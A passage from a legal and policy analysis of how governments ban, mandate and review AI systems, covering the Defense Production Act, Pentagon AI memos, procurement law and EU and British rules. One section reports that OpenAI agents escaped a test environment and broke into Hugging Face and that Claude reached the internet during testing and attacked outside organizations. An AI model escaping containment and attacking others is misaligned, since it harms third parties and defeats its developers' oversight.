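| Sworn certification | An agency that is both customer and judge | Refusal to enforce |
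| Record completed before any announcement | An order from the top | A competitor that supplied the evidence |
| Published reasons | Bargaining over a finding | Refusal to enforce |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | A competitor with financial ties to officials | An order from the top |
| Logs of contacts | A competitor's influence | An agency that is both customer and judge |
| Inspectors general | A competitor's influence and favoritism among staff | An order from the top |
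| Reports to Congress | Refusal to enforce | A competitor's influence |
| Expiry dates | A ban that outlasts the politics behind it | Bargaining over a finding |

Requiring several agencies to consent protects a company only if it can proceed when they deadlock, so the requirement did little for Nippon Steel. By the companies' account, the departments of Defense, State and Treasury thought the proposed security agreement was enough, while the Trade Representative led the opposition. Their disagreement sent the case to a President who had promised to block the deal.

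Biden's statement in March 2024 and Hegseth's post about Anthropic would both have broken a rule that officials must finish the record before anyone announces a result. Requiring a record only before the formal order is much weaker, because CFIUS still had nine months after Biden's statement to produce one. Nobody can stop a President from talking, and staff can often guess what the President wants. But judges could examine the evidence more skeptically when the announcement came first, as Lin did in Anthropic's case.

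A sworn certification puts the person who signs it at risk if it is false. This seems to have some effect, since Michael stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch off Claude after he had to give evidence under oath. The TikTok law required a certification to Congress, but Trump avoided it by taking a route that didn't need one. Certification also becomes a formality when officials can sign a standard sentence without supporting it, as Hegseth did when he ruled out milder measures against Anthropic.

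Published reasons let outsiders check whether the government treats similar companies alike and whether the conditions of a deal match the risk. Officials can defeat this by repeating the words of the statute, as both Presidents did when they found "credible evidence" of a threat from Nippon Steel. Publishing outcomes also helps, and the tariff researchers could detect a pattern because the decisions were public. But publication may not be enough to deter favoritism. Investors seem to have already noticed the pattern, since stock prices reacted less to approvals when a company had given mostly to Republicans.

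Conflict-of-interest rules deal mainly with officials' own money. They would exclude an engineer who owned shares in Tidewell's competitor, but not a politician who wanted a union's endorsement. The main federal criminal conflict-of-interest statute doesn't cover the President. The rules also tend not to cover conflicts between an official's duties, such as negotiating with Tidewell while assessing whether it is dangerous. An agency can easily fix this by giving the assessment to someone else.

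A log of meetings would have helped settle the argument about Cleveland-Cliffs. The companies alleged that Biden and members of his cabinet met McCall at least five times during the review, and they pieced together much of the rest of their account from investor calls and television interviews. A union leader is entitled to meet the President, and officials reviewing a steel merger should probably talk to other steelmakers. A log would have let Nippon Steel learn what the union and the other steelmakers said and respond to it. But people with something to hide can send a message through a senator, which the log would miss, and an entry like "discussed steel industry" is too vague to answer.

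Inspectors general can read internal files and interview staff, so they may find favoritism that no outsider could prove. They are better suited to programs with thousands of decisions, where a pattern shows up, than to a single decision about one company. Each investigates a particular agency and has no authority over the President. The President can remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

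Reports to Congress are among the few safeguards against an administration that refuses to enforce a law, because lawmakers can demand an explanation and withhold money. Lawmakers often don't use these powers. The committees that received Hegseth's six identical letters about Anthropic didn't ask for the missing analysis, and Congress didn't make Trump enforce the TikTok law it had passed. Members of the President's party rarely want a public fight with the White House, so a report is most useful when the other party controls at least one chamber.

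An expiry date forces officials to make their case again, perhaps after the people who wanted the ban have left. But Trump's TikTok orders had expiry dates too, and he kept signing new ones. Expiry can also create more opportunities for bargaining. The tariff exemptions lasted only a year, so companies that had won one had to ask the same officials to renew it. If Lantern's ban ended automatically unless the Harbor Service produced new test results, Tidewell would need a working product to get back into the ports. But if the Service could renew or drop the ban as it pleased, Tidewell might have more success by lobbying.

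## What changes when the government requires an AI system?

If the government wrongly bans Lantern, its supplier, Tidewell, has a strong incentive to hire lawyers and prove the mistake. If the government instead requires every port to use Lantern, Tidewell makes money and has no reason to complain. The requirement can harm rival companies, inspectors who must use a tool they may not trust, and importers whose cargo is delayed when Lantern misreads a form. Notice and rebuttal mostly protect suppliers, so they do little against a bad mandate unless the supplier objects.

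### Who needs a hearing

A supplier may object when the government compels it to deliver. Tidewell knows better than anyone whether it can meet the date and whether Lantern suits the job, so it should be able to respond before the order becomes binding. The order also hurts Tidewell's other customers, who have to wait and may never learn why.

When an agency head tells staff to use Lantern, its supplier, Tidewell, benefits. Rival suppliers can judge whether the agency gave them a fair chance, and inspectors soon learn where the tool fails. The people with the most to lose are often those the agency makes decisions about. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used an automated system to detect unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed some 22,000 accusations that the system had made without human involvement and found that 93 percent were wrong. Some people learned they had been accused only when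 the state took their tax refunds.

A rule that all private ports must use AI affects too many people to give each one a hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) that the Constitution doesn't require individual hearings when a rule applies to more than a few people. Congress later gave the public a chance to comment on most such rules and to challenge them in court. But if the rule requires ports to use Lantern specifically, the makers of competing products have a better claim to an individual hearing.

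| Mandate | Who bears a mistake | How they can object now |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier must deliver | The supplier, and customers who have to wait | The supplier can refuse on limited grounds, appeal to the Commerce Department or sue; the waiting customers have almost nothing |
| Agencies must use a system | Rival suppliers, staff, and people subject to the agency's decisions | Bidders can protest the purchase; other people can usually challenge only a decision in their own case |
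| Private firms must use a system | The firms, their workers and customers, and rival suppliers | Public comment, then court review |

### Priority orders, step by step

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, the act contained seven powers, but Congress let four expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The act therefore no longer lets officials seize a company's software. Title I, which is still in force, lets the President make a company accept defense orders and put them ahead of its other work. It also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities.

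The Pentagon puts defense orders first about 300,000 times a year. Suppose the Navy wants Lantern in its supply depots by June 1, but a private port has already booked all of Tidewell's installers.

1. A Navy official checks that the purchase belongs to an approved defense program. The President doesn't have to be involved, because a 2012 executive order delegated this power for most industrial goods to the Commerce Department, which lets the Pentagon rate its own purchases.
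2. The official writes a priority rating and a delivery date on the order, signs it, and adds a statement that the regulations bind Tidewell. The usual rating, DO, outranks all unrated work. The rarer DX outranks DO.
3. Tidewell has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, or 10 for a DX order. It can't charge the Navy extra because the order is rated.
4. If Tidewell can't meet the date, it must offer the earliest one it can. It may also refuse if the Navy won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the Navy wants something Tidewell doesn't supply. The Commerce Department can take away either of these grounds for refusal.
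5. Once Tidewell accepts, it moves the Navy ahead of the private port. It also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, such as the company that rents it computing power.
6. If Tidewell thinks the order is unfair, it can ask the Commerce Department for an exception and appeal within the department, then go to court. Willful disobedience is a crime with a penalty of up to a year in prison. If the private port sues over the delay, the act protects Tidewell from having to pay damages.

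The private port never gets a hearing. That is tolerable when the port waits three weeks for an installer, but less so if a hospital loses access to a model because the government has taken the computing power.

The powers to make a company accept new work and to allocate goods are much less familiar. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor writes that the government used them to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but that they remain largely untested. Before the President can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, Title I of the Act requires a finding that the material is scarce and critical. Other uses of Title I don't require that finding, so an order aimed at one AI company might not need it, although the Congressional Research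 Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a condition for any use of Title I.

All these powers are temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025 and were due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A stopgap budget law signed in September funds the government until December 11, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of part of that law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), extends the Defense Production Act to the same day. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts, but they can arguably still place rated orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

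A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the act for five years. The bill would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service notes that Presidents can currently use Title I whenever they think it necessary or appropriate for national defense.

### Could the act force a company to change its model?

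Hegseth never carried out his February 2026 threat to use the act against Anthropic's two usage limits. Lawfare reports that within days the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply-chain designation. The strength of the government's legal position would have depended on what it demanded.

The government could most easily have defended a demand for faster delivery of the ordinary product, but Anthropic was already supplying Claude. The Pentagon wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions. Government lawyers could argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the model's weights stay the same. The act's language is very broad, letting the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

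Anthropic could answer that it sells nobody a version of Claude without usage limits, so the government would be demanding a new product. The limits were also among its regular terms of sale, and the Pentagon had bought Claude on those terms for two years. That history helps show that Anthropic didn't invent the terms to avoid a new order, though it doesn't prevent the government from placing one. The Commerce Department can also take away a supplier's right to insist on its regular terms.

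Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government on this question. Dodge, an expert quoted by Courthouse News, points out that nobody has used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. The lack of precedent weakens the government's case somewhat, but it doesn't prove that Congress withheld the power.

Canceling the usage policy might not have helped the Pentagon much. It would have freed the Pentagon from a promise but not changed Claude's training, so the model might still have refused some tasks.

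To change that, the government would have to order Anthropic to retrain Claude, and its legal case for doing so is much weaker. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the act lets them order products a company doesn't normally make. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are skeptical when officials claim vast economic power from ambiguous wording. The government's best textual argument is that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

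Apple fought a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to give the government a power that Congress had chosen to withhold. The FBI relied on an old statute that only fills gaps in courts' powers, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position against an AI company.

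Anthropic could also argue that a company expresses its values through the way it trains a model, and that the First Amendment bars the government from forcing it to express different ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected speech, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The argument seems weaker for a model that only Pentagon staff will see, since no member of the public would mistake its answers for Anthropic's opinions. The argument is stronger if the order requires engineers to write principles for Claude that they reject.

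Forcing a supplier to retrain its model also raises a practical problem, because the retrained model would be new, untested, and built by people who think it is dangerous. Officials who worry that a supplier will hide something in its next release should be reluctant to make that supplier produce a special one.

Hegseth didn't need to win any of these arguments for the threat to work. A company that ignores an order risks criminal penalties, so its lawyers would probably tell it to comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. As Rozenshtein notes, legal uncertainty gives officials leverage. A threat also leaves no determination to challenge and no administrative record for a judge to read. If a company gives in at a private meeting, the public may never learn that the government compelled it.

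### Civilian agencies' rules on using AI

Civilian agencies follow memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its April 2025 memo on AI use, M-25-21, pushes agencies to adopt AI faster but adds precautions for "high-impact" systems, those whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its expected benefits and risks in writing. Afterward, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, and, where appropriate, give people a way to have a human review decisions.

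An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet these conditions. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. The agency has to report the waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. Small pilot projects can also skip some requirements. This structure is reasonable, although the official who grants the waivers is also supposed to promote AI in the agency.

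A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, directs agencies to avoid depending on one vendor by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere. In a third memo, from December 2025, the budget office required vendors of language models to meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Neither April memo covers national security systems.

### The Pentagon's rules

Hegseth's January 9, 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) is mainly about speed. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

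The memo gives commanders strong reasons to have soldiers use AI, though it doesn't order every soldier to do so. Officials will track how much people use each system and base future funding mainly on usage and effect on missions. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Even a commander who thinks a tool is useless therefore has a reason to use it.

The unclassified memo does not require shutting down a system that performs badly. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles do call for the ability to deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways, but Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his memo. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a later national security memorandum from June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days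 to write a joint strategy on AI risk and basic security practices.

GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It grew from 80,000 users that month to 1.5 million in June, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. That growth matches the 1,775 percent increase the Pentagon was advertising, as reported in Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026).

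The number of users can't show whether their work improved. Michael gave one example of a benefit: a report to Congress that would take five hours to draft instead of 200. This could be a real saving if somebody checks the draft. But lawmakers use such reports to supervise the Pentagon, and a mistake that looks plausible could mislead them.

### "Any lawful use"

The memo also gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This has advantages as a general policy. The Pentagon uses models from several companies, and a commander shouldn't have to remember which of them forbids which operation. A single rule also treats suppliers alike and stops each company from setting its own limits on military operations.

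But a use can be lawful and still be beyond what a model can do reliably. No law forbids asking a chatbot to estimate a bridge's load limit from a blurry photograph. Companies set usage limits partly to warn buyers about such tasks, so a buyer who removes those limits has to find out for itself what the product can't do reliably. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, likewise argues that the clause shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government.

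Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, told WashingtonExec (2026) that under the new standard "Oversight becomes something the government must justify adding." She expects this to affect the government's rights to audit and test what it buys. The phrase "any lawful use" does not prevent the Pentagon from also negotiating those rights, which it would be wise to do. A sensible version of the clause would let the Pentagon decide what it may do with a model but require the supplier to disclose what the model does badly.

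### Can the Pentagon do its own checking?

On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon offices responsible for making AI safe and trustworthy. Pentagon officials had told GAO about 378 uses of AI across the department, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO examined uses including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

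As of February, the Pentagon's central AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorized "Responsible AI" jobs (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The council where the military services are supposed to solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with.

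These findings make it hard to believe that the Pentagon has built up its own expertise to replace the judgment of the companies whose limits it is removing. They don't prove that the systems go untested, since the military services do much of the testing themselves and the central office mostly writes guidance. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define the council's role and to address the staff shortage, but it has been slow to act on similar advice before. As of September 2025, it had not finished identifying which of its employees work on AI, according to GAO.

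The reporting lines are a bigger worry than the vacancies. In August 2025 the Pentagon placed its chief AI office under Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board and receives the monthly progress reports on adoption. He therefore supervises both the people who promote AI and the people who are supposed to slow it down when necessary.

Civilian agencies have a related problem. Their use of AI reportedly more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that they needed to collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones. An agency that doesn't know how its earlier purchases turned out is poorly placed to require a particular AI system.

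### Competition and bid protests

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 is the main check on an agency that wants one particular product. It generally requires agencies to let all qualified suppliers compete. If the Harbor Service wants to buy only from Tidewell, the purchase has to fit one of seven exceptions. For example, the agency might show that only one supplier can meet its needs, or that delay would cause serious harm.

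For most of these exceptions, an official must justify the choice in writing and describe the agency's search for other suppliers. Larger contracts need approval from more senior officials, and the agency normally publishes the justification. The agency can't claim urgency because it failed to plan ahead, and an urgent contract normally can't last more than a year. A published justification is much better than a bare statement that Lantern is essential, because competitors can read it and point out false claims.

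A company that wanted the contract can file a bid protest with GAO, which decides within 100 days. A prompt protest usually stops work on the contract in the meantime, though the agency can override this if it can't wait. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always accept its recommendations. The company can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can block the purchase. Tillipman expects protests over Hegseth's memo because it makes "model objectivity" a primary buying criterion without defining the term.

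The system has several gaps that matter for AI. In 2025 the full Federal Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled against Percipient.ai, which sells image-analysis software. The company had complained that an intelligence agency and its main contractor were developing their own software without properly considering Percipient's. The judges held that only an actual or prospective bidder for the main contract can bring such a case. If the Harbor Service hires a large contractor and that contractor picks Lantern, Lantern's rivals may have nowhere to challenge that choice.

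The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and three other developers also fell outside most purchasing rules. They were "other transactions", a flexible kind of contract that Congress created to attract companies that don't usually work for the government. If an agency held a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the agency can award a production contract without a second competition. Speed is a good reason to use these agreements for experiments, but a much weaker one once three million people depend on the result.

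A bid protest protects competition for government contracts, but it doesn't protect the people the product affects. Lantern could win a fair competition and still wrongly hold up thousands of shipments.

### Airbags and *State Farm*

When the government requires a product across a private industry, its lawyers usually have to defend the rule under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department required passive restraints in new cars and let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, which close around passengers on their own. The department estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

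By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach. Under a new President, the department concluded that many people would detach them and leave them off, so the rule might cost a billion dollars and achieve little. The department canceled the rule before it took effect. State Farm, an insurer that pays for injuries, sued.

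The Supreme Court sent the decision back. All nine justices agreed that if the belts were useless, that was a reason to require airbags, which the department had never considered doing. Five of them also faulted the department's reasoning about the belts. Unlike an ordinary belt, an automatic one stays on unless the driver detaches it, so drivers who did nothing would be protected. The department had data showing much higher belt use in cars with automatic belts, and had dismissed it too quickly.

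The decision requires an agency to look at the relevant evidence and give a reason that connects that evidence to its choice. The rule fails if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or an obvious alternative, or if its explanation contradicts its own evidence. As with an exclusion, government lawyers can't supply a better reason later in court. An agency may change its mind after an election, as Justice William Rehnquist emphasized in a partial dissent, but it still has to explain the change.

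If the Transportation Department required every private port to use Lantern, it would have to explain why it didn't choose another product and why it didn't let ports choose any product that passed a test. It would also have to address the inspectors' complaint that Lantern can't read the redesigned form. It couldn't just cite Tidewell's success at one port if the evidence showed failures at six others.

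Judges have applied similar reasoning to a computer system that monitors workers. Congress had told officials to deal with the danger that trucking companies would use electronic logging devices to harass drivers. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out a rule requiring the devices in some trucks because officials hadn't done so. The drivers' objection delayed the devices for years, but it led the Transportation Department to write a better rule with protections against harassment, and the court upheld that rule in 2016.

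Orders to the government's own staff are mostly exempt from this process, because the law on public comment excludes military functions, internal management and contracts. A separate statute requires agencies to publish purchasing policies for comment if the policies significantly affect outsiders, except in urgent cases. A clause that every AI supplier must accept plausibly has that effect, but Hegseth announced it in an internal memo.

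### What a mandate should have to prove

If nobody has shown a product to be unsafe, that is a reason to permit it but not to require it, though officials often defend requirements this way. A harmless product can still be useless, and a mandate forces people who have found something better to give it up.

A test without errors also doesn't prove that a system's error rate is negligible. Suppose Lantern reads 300 manifests without an error. If its true error rate were 1 percent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.99^300), so an error rate close to 1 percent is hard to rule out. At a 1 percent error rate, a port that handles 50,000 containers a year would have 500 errors, which inspectors could find and learn from. A country that handles ten million containers a year would have 100,000 errors.

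A mandate should have to do better than what people would choose for themselves, whereas the threshold for an exclusion compares the harm of two mistakes. So the government should first show that the system beats the best alternative at the actual task. Suppose inspectors find 70 of 100 planted packages with their old checklist, 78 with Lantern, and 85 with a rival product. Lantern improves on the checklist, but the Harbor Service still shouldn't require it. The comparison has to use real inspectors on a busy shift, because testing Lantern alone wouldn't show whether they will ignore its warnings or trust it too much.

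Next, officials should show that people can tolerate the failures. This depends on who suffers the errors and whether they can undo them, as well as on the average error rate. A late container of garden chairs is a nuisance, but someone whose bank account is emptied by a false fraud accusation may lose their home. For decisions that can do such serious harm, the agency needs a human with the time and authority to overrule the system, and a quick appeal for the person affected.

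The government also has to avoid unsafe dependence on one supplier. If every port uses Lantern, a smuggler who discovers its blind spot can use it at all of them, rather than at the fifth that would use Lantern if the ports were split evenly among five products. Before anyone discovers the blind spot, both arrangements may miss the same number of containers on average, so officials who look only at averages will underrate this danger. The government can avoid most of it by requiring a capability and letting ports pick the product. The products should actually be different, though, because five programs built on the same underlying model may share its blind spots.

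Finally, the agency should be able to stop using the required system. Trucking companies normally have 60 days to replace a logging device after regulators remove it from the approved list. A port would need its records in a format that other software can read, inspectors who still practice the manual procedure, and a date on which the mandate ends unless new evidence supports it. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude from its systems, which suggests how dependent on a model an agency can become within two years. Hegseth's memo helps by requiring AI systems to have replaceable parts that other companies can connect to without the original supplier's help.

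Demanding this much proof can delay a mandate that would save lives. While the airbag dispute continued through the 1980s, people died in cars without airbags. Congress finally required airbags in a 1991 law, and they have since saved more than 50,000 American lives. But the early ones inflated with enough force to kill children and small adults in minor crashes, causing more than 290 deaths by 2008. In 1997 regulators allowed gentler airbags, and then let some owners install off switches. A mandate can be right overall and still need correction, which is easier if officials start with some of the ports and measure the results before adding the rest.

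### A lighter test in wartime

Hegseth wants officials to approach risks "as if we were at war." In an actual war, much of the argument for caution is weaker. If drones are killing soldiers every night, the alternative to an imperfect detection system may be no system at all. The enemy also adapts, so the results of a six-month trial may be out of date by the time it ends. And it would be odd to require more certainty about software than about a battle plan, since officers already send people into danger on uncertain evidence.

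So a commander should be able to require a promising system after a few days of field use, without a formal comparison of every product. The case for dropping the other conditions is weaker. Soldiers need a fallback even more than port inspectors do, since an enemy will try to make the system fail at the worst moment. Keeping a manual procedure and a second supplier is a small burden compared with discovering in battle that neither exists. Priority orders also suit wartime because they get a working product to the front sooner, whereas forced retraining delivers an untested one.

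The lighter test should apply only to the fighting, and only while it lasts. Hegseth applies his wartime approach to the whole department, "from front to back", and describes a race that will last for the foreseeable future. But an office that drafts reports to Congress can wait for a proper trial. Tying the lighter test to a declared emergency, as the House bill would do for priority orders, would help only a little, because Presidents declare emergencies easily and often extend them for years. It would be better to tie the test to a named operation and have the mandate expire after 90 days unless the commander reports how the system has performed.

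## How do the European Union, Britain and other countries handle it?

Most of the American powers protect the government's own systems or keep out foreign suppliers. The European Union's AI Act treats AI more like an ordinary consumer product. Officials can take a product off the market if it breaks the safety rules, whoever made it. National authorities oversee most AI systems, meaning finished products such as Lantern. The European Commission, the EU's executive, oversees general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

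### National authorities and risky systems

Each of the EU's 27 member countries appoints market surveillance authorities to police AI products. There are about 2,000 of these authorities, including Italy's cybersecurity agency, according to the law firm CMS (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). Their expertise is bound to vary.

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority must evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, the authority can demand the developer's documentation and training data, and even the source code if other checks have not been enough. If the system breaks the AI Act's rules, the authority orders the company to fix or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not, the authority bans or restricts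 the system in its own country.

An older product-safety regulation gives the company at least 10 working days to respond before the authority issues an order. In an emergency the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. It must also state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal, normally to a national court.

A national ban can then spread to other EU countries. The authority sends the details, including the company's arguments, to the Commission and the other countries. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the system does something the act prohibits outright. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the product too. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether it is justified. The officials reviewing the ban don't all work for the same head of government,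 whereas American agencies do. But silence counts as agreement, so an authority with no engineers to spare can end up endorsing a ban it never examined.

Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, a compliance guide, lists fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and up to €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches.

Article 79 limits this route by requiring a breach of the act as well as a danger. The strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lantern, which screens cargo, probably isn't high-risk, so an authority might find that it misses dangerous containers and still have no rule to enforce. Even for high-risk systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

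Under the same amendments, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must answer within four months. Central supervision spares companies conflicting decisions from 27 countries, but it removes the round of objections that might catch one authority's mistake.

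### The Commission and general-purpose models

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's documents don't show whether it complies with the act, or to investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. An alert from a panel of independent experts can prompt such an investigation. Panel members serve renewable 24-month terms, and no country can have more than three, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. A rule on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires them to publish their financial and other interests.

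*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, demand the weights, the source code and the same access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't watch the tests and learn what the evaluators are looking for. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the company can object to an expert it thinks is biased. In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Acquisition Security Council doesn't have to test a product.

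Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to comply with the act, reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company can also offer to reduce a systemic risk itself, and the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter.

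Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The company gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. It can name outside lawyers and technical experts in advance, who can normally read the full versions as long as they don't pass on what they learn. This partly solves a problem in American court cases, where a lawyer with a security clearance may see the evidence but have no engineer to explain it. But the Commission's arrangement was designed for business secrets, and a government would be much more reluctant to show outside engineers an informer's report. The Commission can also withhold documents in exceptional cases and doesn't have to share its internal papers.

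In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious harm. The regulation sets no end date for this temporary ban and no deadline for completing a case. Mishcon's *Article 94*, a law firm's annotated copy of the act, notes that model developers also have the general product-safety rights, so they should at least get a prompt hearing afterward.

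A company can challenge any of these decisions in the EU's courts, as Mishcon's *Recital 169* confirms. The judges can replace the Commission's fine with a lower or higher one. This review matters because the Commission investigates the company, decides whether it broke the rules and sets the penalty. The AI Office may also have too few specialists to use its powers well. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that under a third of its staff work on AI safety.

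### Military and national-security uses

None of this would have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. The act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes, according to Mishcon's *Article 2*. If the German army rejected a supplier for limiting how its AI could be used, the supplier would have to rely on German law and other EU law, such as defense purchasing rules.

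The word "exclusively" limits the exception, so if an army and a hospital use the same system, the law still covers the hospital's use. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is ordinary police work. Cameras in a railway station, for example, might be used to find both bombers and pickpockets.

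### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organizations. On August 2, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.

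By early September, the AI Office had sent its first requests for information to several developers, which it did not name, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews story cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

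On December 4, Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. But the Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or accused either company of a breach.

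If proceedings open, the companies will probably argue that the act exempts research. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for Apollo Research, an AI safety research organization, analyzed that question before the incidents. One exemption covers AI developed and used only for scientific research, so it poorly fits a model the company also plans to sell. The other covers research, testing and development before a company sells a model or puts it to use. Pistillo thinks the act could cover a company's own everyday use of a finished model, but arguably doesn't cover testing before such use. This favors the companies if the models that escaped were still in development, but less so if they were already on sale.

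The European Commission can answer that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice, which the Commission says most of them have signed, applies this duty to a model's whole life, including its development. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the act to something Parliament exempted. The testing exemption also doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it is unlikely to include an accidental escape.

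The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on the models each company sells in Europe than if it fined a company for the escape alone. It could ask what the escapes revealed about the dangers of those models and whether the company updated its risk assessment, without regulating the test itself.

### British reviews of investments

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 sets up a review process similar to that of CFIUS, but it covers British buyers as well as foreign ones. A buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. Civil servants in the Cabinet Office's Investment Security Unit collect evidence from other departments and the intelligence agencies, and a single minister decides. The minister can also start a review of a deal that nobody reported, generally up to five years after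 it closes.

The British government has 30 working days to decide whether to call in a deal it has been told about, then another 30 to assess it. The minister can add 45 more, but any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. To block a deal or attach conditions, the minister must conclude that it is more likely than not that a national-security risk exists, and that the order is necessary and proportionate. The risk test can be met even when harm is unlikely, because only the existence of the risk has to be probable.

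The minister must consider what the companies say but doesn't have to show them the intelligence or a draft of the decision. The published notice of an order summarizes the reasons, sometimes in a sentence or two. For example, in 2022 the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, explaining only that the technology might help build defense capabilities that could threaten Britain. As this case shows, the act can apply to technology licenses as well as share sales.

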